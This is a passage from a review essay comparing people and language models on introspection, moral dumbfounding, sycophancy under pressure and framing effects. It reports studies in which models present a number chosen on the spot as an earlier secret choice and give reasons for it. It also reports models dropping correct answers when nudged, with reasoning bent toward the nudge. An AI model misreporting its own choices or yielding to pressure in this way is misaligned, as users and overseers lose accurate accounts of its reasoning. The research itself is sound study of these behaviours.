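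Lindsey ran this test with 50 combinations of sentence and word. Adding the pattern for bread reduced the denials more than adding the pattern for another word. Adding it only after the inserted reply did not have a similar effect, so the model apparently used what it had computed before the reply to decide whether it had intended the reply. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models.

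Such access is limited. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an artificially added concept only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated that experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could often detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

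In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) located part of the check in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. A model stores intermediate results for each token as it reads, for later use. When the researchers asked Llama to name any interesting food, it had largely settled on one before writing a word. If they began its reply with "Haggis is", it could report that the opening was not its own.

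They then replaced the stored results for that question with the results for a request to describe haggis. The text did not change, but the model became much less likely to report the insertion. Across five topics, the probability started between 56% and 99%, then fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar result for the sources of answers. Swapping the stored results for a question often changed whether a model said that its answer came from a document, even though the document and the answer were the same.

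A model can therefore compare a reply with what it was inclined to say, which is more than rereading the reply. A person does something similar when she looks at the card in her hand and thinks she would never have picked that face. This still differs from remembering which face she pointed to.

### A secret choice that did not exist

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why the difference matters. Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Later, Shkolnikov asked which option each had chosen.

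A model's internal state depends on the text it has processed, and up to "DONE" the text was identical in every run, so one run could not have contained a secret choice of 3 and another a secret choice of 7. The models' later answers were spread across the ten options, and repeating the question could produce a different number each time. The models were choosing a number when Shkolnikov asked for it, though they presented it as one they had already chosen.

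When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that answer about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also had the models generate a choice, which involves a random draw among the likely next tokens, and added the result to the conversation. Their later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. Their explanations followed it too, so a model may give reasons for an option that a random draw selected.

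Models can still settle some things in advance. A model that writes a chain of thought before "DONE" could record a choice there and consult it later, if the chain of thought stays in the context. Llama-3.1-70B had also largely settled on a food before it began to write, but the question produced this leaning, which would be the same each time the model read the same text.

"The model's own choice" can mean the option it leans towards or the option it happened to produce in a particular run. Suppose a model picks reply B in 95 runs out of 100, and a researcher replaces "B" with "A" in one of them. The model could notice that A is an unlikely answer for it to have given. If it picks B in only 55 runs out of 100, A is almost as likely. Once the model has processed the edited text, it is in the same state as in the 45 runs where it picked A, so it has no way to detect the swap.

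A person who almost chose the other face still has a memory of pointing to the one she picked, even after the cards are secretly switched. If she accepts the wrong card, she has either failed to use information she probably has or decided not to mention it. A model whose only record has been perfectly edited has no such information, so accepting the edit is not the same failure. DeepSeek-R1 did fail in the same way as the person when it agreed that it had preferred A, because its answer, "B", was still in its context.

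### Making the two tests match

The table sets out how much the existing tests differ. Two of the results are almost identical, but they came from very different situations.

| Who took the test | Available record of the real choice | How the person or model could report a swap | Swaps not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's human raters | Memory | By objecting unprompted | 91% |
| Wu's nine most accurate models | Choice and reasons in the context | By objecting unprompted | At most 1.5% accepted |
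| DeepSeek-R1 without its reasons | Choice in the context | By objecting unprompted | 51.7% accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with an inserted reply | None in the context | By answering a direct question | About 91% |

A matched experiment would give people and models the same pairs of replies and vary whether both can see a record of their original choice and reasons. In one version, people would have that record in writing, as Wu's models did, and researchers would send them a message saying that they had preferred the other reply. In the other version, researchers would replace the model's choice and remove its reasons, while people would see only the swapped reply. Both groups should have the same chances to report a swap: first unprompted, then when asked whether anything seemed odd, and finally by marking the swapped pairs on a list that also contains genuine ones.

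Researchers would also need to know how strong each preference was before they changed it. They can measure this in a model by repeating the question, but for a person they would have to rely on her confidence or on how often similar people agree. Wu found that models accepted false attributions more often when their preference was weak, but Wu counted a preference as strong whenever it matched the original human rating. The inserted text would also have to match the model's usual style, or the test would partly measure how well the model recognises its own writing.

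To measure the effect of pressure to agree, a study needs a separate condition in which someone correctly states the person's or model's choice and then disagrees with it. Without that condition, a model that says "you're right, I preferred A" and a rater who politely explains the wrong reply would both count as having missed the misattribution, even if they had noticed it.

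## What do people and models do when their moral reasons are refuted?

Most people keep a moral judgement even after an interviewer refutes their reasons for it, and some admit they have no reason left. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. Estimates of how many people do this range from about 2% to 75%, depending on what researchers count as lacking a reason. Language models rarely run out of reasons, but no published study appears to have tested what a model does when its moral reasons are refuted one after another.

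### The interview about Julie and Mark

The idea comes from interviews that Scott Murphy, then an honours student, held with about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described them in *Moral dumbfounding*, a university report that never appeared in a journal. In the best-known story from the interviews, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

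At first, only 20% of the students said that this was OK. The interviewer argued with the others, using details the researchers had put in the story to rule out harm. If a student brought up birth defects, he pointed to the two kinds of contraception. If she expected the siblings to suffer emotionally, he replied that no harm had come to them, and if she called the act disgusting, he replied that this did not make it wrong. By the end, 32% said it was OK.

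The students also discussed a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human body from the pathology lab where she works. Two other tasks asked whether they themselves would drink juice after someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and whether they would sell their soul to the experimenter for two dollars, on a paper marked as not legally binding. For comparison, the researchers included the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife, because they expected it to make people reason.

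The researchers recorded when students changed their minds, dropped arguments, made unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong", or said they could not explain their view. Twenty-three students said they could not explain their view about the siblings, 13 about selling their soul, 11 about the body and only two about Heinz.

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) used these results to support the theory that moral reasoning does not normally cause moral judgement. On this theory, someone who hears about Julie and Mark feels a flash of revulsion, knows at once that they did wrong, and only then looks for reasons. Refuting those reasons leaves the judgement in place because it never depended on them. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt called knowing that something is wrong and explaining why "completely separate processes". He also said that some students were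 puzzled to find they had no reasons, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded".

This inference goes further than the interviews support. A student who loses an argument has failed to defend her reasons, but they may still have caused her judgement. The 68% who still disapproved at the end also include anyone who had a reason the interviewer had not refuted. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) note in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that critics also doubt that people see sex between siblings as harmless.

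### Students who dropped reasons they still believed

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) tested that doubt in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

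The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students picked their reasons from a printed list and could add their own. The interviewer read a counterargument that ended with the statement that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 students who heard it changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. During the interview, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

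These students looked dumbfounded, yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, who all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm. Ten students had also said that incest breaks a moral rule, a reason the counterargument had not addressed, but seven of them went on to say they had no strong reason.

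In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove even by their own standards. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the story, said whether they believed it was harmless, and said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong if nobody gets hurt. Fourteen students thought that the act was harmless and that harmless acts of this kind are acceptable. Ten of them had approved of what the siblings did, and the researchers interviewed the other four:

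- One changed her verdict.
- One gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable.
- One said he had only meant to report what society thinks.
- One saw the contradiction and kept his verdict.

Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or 1.9%. The rate is so low partly because the 53 include everyone who approved or had a reason to disapprove. Only three students truly condemned the siblings without a reason, and one of them did not change their judgment. Three students are far too few to show what people usually do once they have no reasons left. A more useful result is that ten of the 14 students with no reason to condemn the siblings had not condemned them, as we would expect of people who respond to reasons.

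Royzman and colleagues concede that some students may have inferred the harm from their feeling that the act was wrong. A student who did so could cite the harm, but it would not be her motivating reason. In the third study, doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval, and disgust did not predict it after the researchers controlled for those doubts. This counts against Haidt's claim that a flash of revulsion produces the judgment, but a correlation cannot show whether the doubts or the disapproval came first.

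People may also have a reason that is too large to put into words, as Astuti and Bloch (2015) suggest in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, based on their fieldwork in Madagascar. People there expected incest to make crops fail and canoes overturn, but could not satisfactorily explain why. Astuti and Bloch think that incest threatens the whole system of kinship by raising the thought that no rule is binding, and that American students may sense something similar. The difficulty is that almost anyone who cannot give a reason could have one of this kind.

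### Counting only those who admit it

In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that dumbfounding exists, though they accept that it is less common than the first report suggested. They point out that people readily endorse reasons when a researcher supplies them. In earlier work, McHugh and others calculated a false-exclusion rate of 50% for the criteria Royzman and colleagues used to decide whom to count, and a rate below 10% for their own criteria. Between 17% and 19% of people in that work gave a dumbfounded answer about the siblings.

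In their 2023 paper, McHugh and colleagues looked for dumbfounding outside the West. Participants judged an act and read three counterarguments. They then read a defense of the act and a question about how it could be wrong. They could answer that nothing was wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounding. They replaced the two most offensive stories for the sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

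| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug for a dying wife | 19.0% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | 21.4% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Sex between siblings | 16.7% | 18.2% | not used |
| Eating part of a dead body | 31.0% | 24.3% | not used |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not used | not used | 8.7% |
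| Eating the family's dead dog | not used | not used | 16.2% |
| At least one story | 50.0% | 49.2% | 39.1% |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the story about the dead body, and 38.2% gave the dumbfounded answer. The percentages include people who saw nothing wrong and so had no judgement to defend. Among Indian participants who still condemned the siblings, 33 of 109 (30%) admitted they had no reason.

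The results for the stolen drug fit poorly with Haidt's theory. He expected people to reason about that dilemma, but in China eight people had no reason to give for condemning the theft, and seven had none for condemning the siblings. McHugh and colleagues instead attribute dumbfounding to habit. People learn to class an act as wrong by repeatedly treating it that way, and they may never discuss why, especially if the subject is taboo. For example, in 2016 a Scottish petitions committee took less than a minute to reject, without debate, a proposal to legalise incest between consenting adults.

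The bridge story raises a doubt about the measure, because the man's death is an obvious reason not to push him. People who said they couldn't think of a reason had probably thought of this one but felt the counterarguments had defeated it. McHugh and colleagues still count that as dumbfounding, because the person keeps a judgement she admits she cannot support. But in the survey they took this admission at face value, and Royzman and colleagues had found that students would say they had no reason when they did.

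| What researchers counted, for the sibling story | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Said at least once that they could not explain their view (Björklund and colleagues) | About 30 | About 75% |
| Still disapproved at the end (Björklund and colleagues) | About 30 | 68% |
| Chose "I don't have a strong reason" (Royzman and colleagues) | 28 | 54% |
| Chose "I can't think of a reason", India (McHugh and colleagues) | 181 | 18% |
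| Had no reason by their own standards and would not budge (Royzman and colleagues) | 53 | 1.9% |

The share of people counted as having no reason also depends on whether researchers include those who say only "it's just wrong". In an earlier study by McHugh and others, 11% to 25% of people admitted having no reason, depending on the story. Including those who only declared the act wrong raised the range to 26% to 43%. Royzman and colleagues object that such a declaration may express a principle. In their third study, students who made such a declaration were more likely to believe that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself.

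Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but limited to a minority. Many people who look dumbfounded have a reason that they have stopped defending.

### Models that sound principled

Models tend to do the opposite and offer elaborate moral reasons when asked. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma and five others, then had another model sort the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest two abstract principles. The models' answers fell into the highest two stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people.

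In some models, these high-stage reasons came with choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. The mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the moral development that normally produces such talk. Across all 13 models, however, reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the mismatch is not typical.

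It is also unclear what makes a choice low-stage. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts, because someone can defend stealing the drug, or leaving it, at any stage. Kasat and colleagues treat the models' similar scores on all six dilemmas as a sign that the models were not reasoning about each problem. But a philosopher who applied the same principles to every dilemma would also get similar scores. The researchers also acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to say.

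*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that give further grounds for suspicion. Models' judgements of particular cases departed from their stated principles, and models changed their justifications depending on who was asking.

Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), a reply to MoReBench's creators, that low scores on tests of moral reasoning can also come from the scoring. In MoReBench, models write about moral dilemmas, and a judge model checks each answer against a list of points that philosophers wrote for that dilemma. When Zhu and Lazar had models write such lists themselves, the lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

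They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the test's rule that points should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Much of the models' apparent weakness therefore came from the test's requirements and scoring.

However, small models did about as well at writing lists. Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's ordinary answers scored only 54%. Either it is easy to list relevant considerations, or the judge was too lenient to tell good lists from mediocre ones. Zhu and Lazar distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a sound answer. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the lists are evidence that models are receptive to moral reasons, but not that they react to them.

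### Pushing a model to change its verdict

Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how models react to pressure in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, also from June 2026. They asked nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. They then asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. A helpful nudge pointed to the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and a misleading nudge pointed to the other. For each model, they calculated

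compliance asymmetry = (share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge) / (share of right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge)

A value well above 1 means that the model follows good advice more readily than bad.

| Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

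Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral questions. But the models' first answers to those questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it can't tell the two kinds of pressure apart, because both contradict what it said, and an asymmetry near 1 is almost inevitable.

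Kim and Flanigan take the low accuracy as a sign that models have less to base their answers on when the questions are moral. The format of the questions may also have contributed. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, because the researchers made each position correct equally often.

The nudges also contained no arguments, so giving way to one is not the same as accepting a refutation. It is closer to the sycophancy that other researchers have found when users disagree with a model's ordinary preferences. The models varied widely in how often they gave way. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers, and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%. All nine models were older, and newer ones may behave differently.

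Asking the models to reason before answering made them change their answers more often when nudged. They corrected 51.0% of their wrong moral answers and abandoned 50.7% of their right ones. Kim and Flanigan read 500 chains of thought from cases in which a model had abandoned a right answer. The nudge had corrupted the reasoning in 82% of the moral cases, compared with 63% of the factual ones. In the rest, the model usually reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one. Models can therefore argue for a moral answer that they would not have given without the nudge.

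### Taboo stories for chatbots

The closest thing to a dumbfounding test on models is *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, in which researchers gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 stories about harmless but taboo acts. The models were slightly more lenient than people. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how much it would bother someone, not on how harmful they judged it. Haidt's theory predicts this pattern for people who feel revulsion. If models have no such feelings, they must have picked up the pattern from human writing.

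GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often agreed to help with them when a user asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the user was openly malicious. This gap between judgement and action is clearer than the one Kasat and colleagues reported, because it does not depend on assigning a stage to a choice. The gap may still be defensible, since a person can disapprove of something harmless and still think others should be free to do it.

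In a 2024 presentation, Bonnay and Enguehard described asking ChatGPT to rate, from 0 to 10, how wrong similar acts were. Such ratings can show whether models share people's taboos. They can't show whether a model would change its verdict, find another reason or admit that it had none if an interviewer refuted each reason it gave.

### Endless reasons or silence?

There is a good case for preferring a model that always has another reason. People often have several reasons for a judgement, and they can lose one without having to give up the judgement. Someone who opposes a new road because of noise, cost and flooding doesn't have to change her mind if the noise estimate is wrong. A model that can list all three reasons has at least recognised what matters, and anyone can check whether its reasons are good, which they can't do when a person stays silent.

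But reasons are weak evidence if they come too easily. We can compare how likely the behaviour is in someone who responds to reasons and in someone who does not:

strength of evidence = P(behaviour | responds to reasons) / P(behaviour | does not)

Suppose a fluent model would offer another reason 98% of the time, whether or not it responds to reasons. The likelihood ratio is 1, so another reason is no evidence either way. Now suppose that 10% of people who respond to reasons would fall silent, compared with 30% of those who don't respond to reasons. The likelihood ratio for silence is one-third, so silence would be evidence against responsiveness. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

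Admitting that she has no reason left can also count in a person's favour, because it means she has recognised that her arguments failed, which many people find hard. She is receptive to the refutation even though she does not react by changing her verdict. In earlier interviews by McHugh and others, dumbfounded answers came with longer pauses, more expressions of doubt and more attempts to find a reason. A model that replaces every refuted reason with a new one may never have to acknowledge that its arguments failed.

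A judgement also doesn't have to come with a reason that the person can state. Lacewing discusses how moral intuitions could develop into a kind of expertise. For example, an experienced teacher may reliably sense that a pupil is being cruel rather than playful without being able to say how she can tell. Her judgements respond to reasons if they change when the pupil's behaviour changes in relevant ways. But if McHugh and colleagues are right about habit, a person who can't state a reason may only be applying a label she learned long ago, and would apply it whatever the details.

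The number of reasons someone offers is therefore poor evidence for or against their responding to reasons. A better test is whether their verdict changes when a refutation is sound and stays the same when it is not. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a related criticism in *Beyond Verdicts*, that tests of models' moral competence focus too much on whether their verdicts match people's.

The sensitivity measure *R* − *I* would suit such a test. Sound refutations would count as the relevant changes, and unsound ones stated just as confidently would count as the irrelevant changes. Researchers would first have to ask people and models whether they accepted the facts of the story and which of those facts would change their minds. They could also ask a model to defend the opposite verdict, to find out how easily it produces reasons for whatever verdict it is given.

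Existing studies provide only part of this. Kim and Flanigan nudged models without giving an argument, which comes close to measuring *I* for models. The interviews about Julie and Mark were an attempt to measure *R* for people, but a refutation that relies on the act being harmless is not sound for someone who has good reason to doubt that it was harmless.

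## Are models swayed by irrelevant wording more than people are?

Someone who responds to reasons should keep her judgement when only the wording of a question changes. People often fail to do this, including professional philosophers judging cases they know well. Language models have often done worse, and some react to details that hardly affect people, such as whether a question is worded so that the answer they favour is "yes" or "no". Newer models do much better on some of these tests but not on others. Few studies have given people and models the same task.

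### Two descriptions of one disease

A framing effect is a change of judgement caused by a change of wording that leaves the relevant facts the same. The classic example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An unusual disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader must choose between a sure option and a gamble. Each participant read one of two versions:

| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
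|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that none will |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will |

If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so the two sure options have the same outcome. The two gambles are also the same, and each saves 200 people on average. Either preference is reasonable, but a reader should have the same one in both versions. As Kühberger (2023) recounts in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, about 75% chose the sure option in the first version and about 25% in the second. The wording must therefore have decided the choice for at least half the people.

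Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose that saving *x* people feels worth √*x*. Saving 200 for certain then feels worth √200, or 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 feels worth only √600/3, or 8.2. If losing *x* people feels like −√*x*, 400 certain deaths feel like −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like −16.3. People would therefore prefer the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

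Later experiments have found the effect many times. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of people recruited through the website Mechanical Turk chose the sure option when they read "saved", and 41.0% when they read "die". About a quarter of these people had seen the problem before, but this made no clear difference. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, the "saved" wording made the odds of choosing the sure option about 3.5 times as high (a standardized effect size of 0.69). In Many Labs, a large project that repeated well-known experiments, it made the odds three times as high (an effect size of 0.60).

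### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

The two versions may not mean quite the same thing. If a reader takes the numbers as minimums, she may think "200 people will be saved" means that some of the other 400 could survive too, while "400 people will die" means that even more could die, which makes the sure option look worse than the gamble. Someone who switched choices between the versions for this reason would be responding to a real difference between the options as she understood them.

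In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) discusses this idea as the "lower-bounding hypothesis". Researchers can test it by completing the description to state that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. In most earlier studies, complete descriptions removed the framing effect, as the hypothesis predicts. DeKay and Dou (2024) found that some of the effect remained, but only 97 people had read the complete versions. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, planning for 480 of them to read complete descriptions, and the effect persisted.

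Ambiguity probably still explains part of the usual result, since the framing effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on which details the descriptions leave out. A fair test of models should therefore also use complete descriptions, because a model could read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" for the same reasons a person might.

### Philosophers and familiar cases

Expertise does not appear to protect people from these effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order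 affected philosophers about as much as the other groups, and it also affected whether they later endorsed general principles relevant to such cases.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a version of the disease problem. Philosophers again showed order and framing effects no smaller than those in other academics. Philosophers who said they knew the problems, already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue were no less affected. Making participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case did not help either.

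An order effect can be reasonable if the first case draws attention to something that also matters in the second. This defence works poorly for philosophers who already knew both cases, because they should have had less to learn from the order.

### Models facing a sure option and a gamble

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model saw every problem in both its gain and loss wordings, 30 times each. The researchers also gave a version of the task to 198 students. The table includes two online samples from *Online panels in social science research* for comparison.

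| Who chose | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 69% | 49% | 19 |
| Prime Panels participants | 64% | 37% | 27 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 74% | 41% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |

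Most of the models had larger gaps than any of the human groups. The student figure is the least reliable comparison, because all the students saw the disease and fund problems worded as gains, then the storm and wildfire problems worded as losses, so their gap mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and order. It also covers only decisions in which students had looked at no more than one of the seven available cards of extra information.

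The human and model percentages also measure different things. The 62-point gap for GPT-4.1 describes how often one model changes its answer over many runs, whereas a gap across a group of people, as with the stockings, does not show how strongly the wording swayed any one person. The model is more easily swayed than the average person, but perhaps not more easily than the people who are swayed by wording.

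When the models could read four information cards before choosing, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so GPT-4.1 may have stopped gambling because of those reasons rather than because it was less sensitive to wording.

Models that reason before answering seem to be less swayed by irrelevant wording. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and ran a matched experiment on people. The wording swayed the conversational models but not the reasoning models. On this kind of problem, some models are already less swayed by wording than most groups of people.

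Other tasks show large effects across many models. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other. Chandramouli and Gernand report that in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the kind of advice seven models gave in about a third of high-stakes cases. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

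### Answering "no" whichever way the question runs

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families. In their first study, they gave 22 realistic dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, they had a stronger omission bias; that is, they favoured doing nothing over acting more often than people did.

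In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias, along with a bias toward answering "no" that people did not have. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice depended on how the user phrased the question. For example, a user could ask "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" If those are the only two options, a consistent adviser who answers "no" to one question must answer "yes" to the other.

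Only this yes–no bias is clearly a response to irrelevant wording. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that prefers inaction may be applying a defensible principle more strictly than most people do. But no such principle justifies giving opposite advice because the same question was phrased in reverse. 404 Media reports that, according to the paper, companies may have introduced or amplified the bias while training their models to behave well as chatbots.

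Two other studies found that the format of a question affects models' answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that they leaned towards "no" instead, even where "no" meant agreement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

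Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether newer models still have the yes–no bias. Huang asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, and calculated

bias = P(endorses the action when that means "yes") − P(endorses it when that means "no")

A model that ignores the wording scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first, although Huang got fewer usable answers from it than planned. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for whichever answer the question listed second accounted for the other −0.21. If the question had listed "no" first, the two preferences would have partly cancelled, leaving a bias of −0.49.

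GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, scored only −0.08 without reasoning. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their meanings and order, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a bias of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Neither release date nor size predicted how biased a model was.

Reasoning reduced some of these biases but did not reliably remove them. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's score about 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

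Huang also let most of the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed in 99.3% of cases, and the decisions matched the models' ratings of the same actions well. The models therefore seem to have had fairly stable views that the yes-or-no format obscured. But a user who asks a yes-or-no question still gets the distorted answer. Huang did not give people the same test, so these figures do not show how much worse models are than people.

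### Adding an emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to short descriptions of people's actions. In one case, the narrator bought a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, by an average of 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, positive emotions raised ratings by 0.12 points and negative emotions lowered them by 0.24.

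Saim and Jiang report that emotions reversed up to 20% of moral judgements. This figure comes from a different set of cases, in which people said what they deserved. For example, one woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, and another expects it because she cheated on him. They compared two reasonable claims with two unreasonable ones and counted a reversal when the unreasonable pair received the higher average rating. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 20% of groups when the claims included a negative emotion. The rate was 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

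The comparison with people is weak. Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of the acts and concluded that people do not share the models' pattern. But the four people's ratings rose on average by 0.20 with a positive emotion and by 0.25 with a negative one, about the same size as GPT-5.1's changes. One person's ratings rose by 0.85 with a negative emotion. The people also rated all three versions of every act, so they could have noticed that only the emotion had changed, while the models rated each version separately.

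The emotions may also have been relevant. Remorse tended to make the models more lenient, and someone who feels remorse may recognise that she did wrong. That could be a good reason to judge her less harshly, though it is harder to justify treating her act as more acceptable. An emotion has less bearing on whether someone deserves dinner, so the reversals are better evidence of a failing than the changes in the first set.

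### Condemning a judgement the models also make

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether models condemn others for a judgement they make themselves. They repeated an experiment on people by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019) with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. A man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The participant estimates how likely each is to be the pilot, then estimates again after learning that one of them spoke to air traffic control.
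2. After some unrelated questions, the participant reads that a man and a woman have both performed surgery. "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The participant rates this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness.

Like most people, the models initially judged that the man was more likely to be the pilot. They then rated Person X more harshly than people did. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time. People were less critical when Person X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models rated those statements just as harshly.

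Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own estimates give them a partial defence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone who has performed surgery is a doctor are

odds before the evidence × (share of doctors who perform surgery / share of nurses who do)

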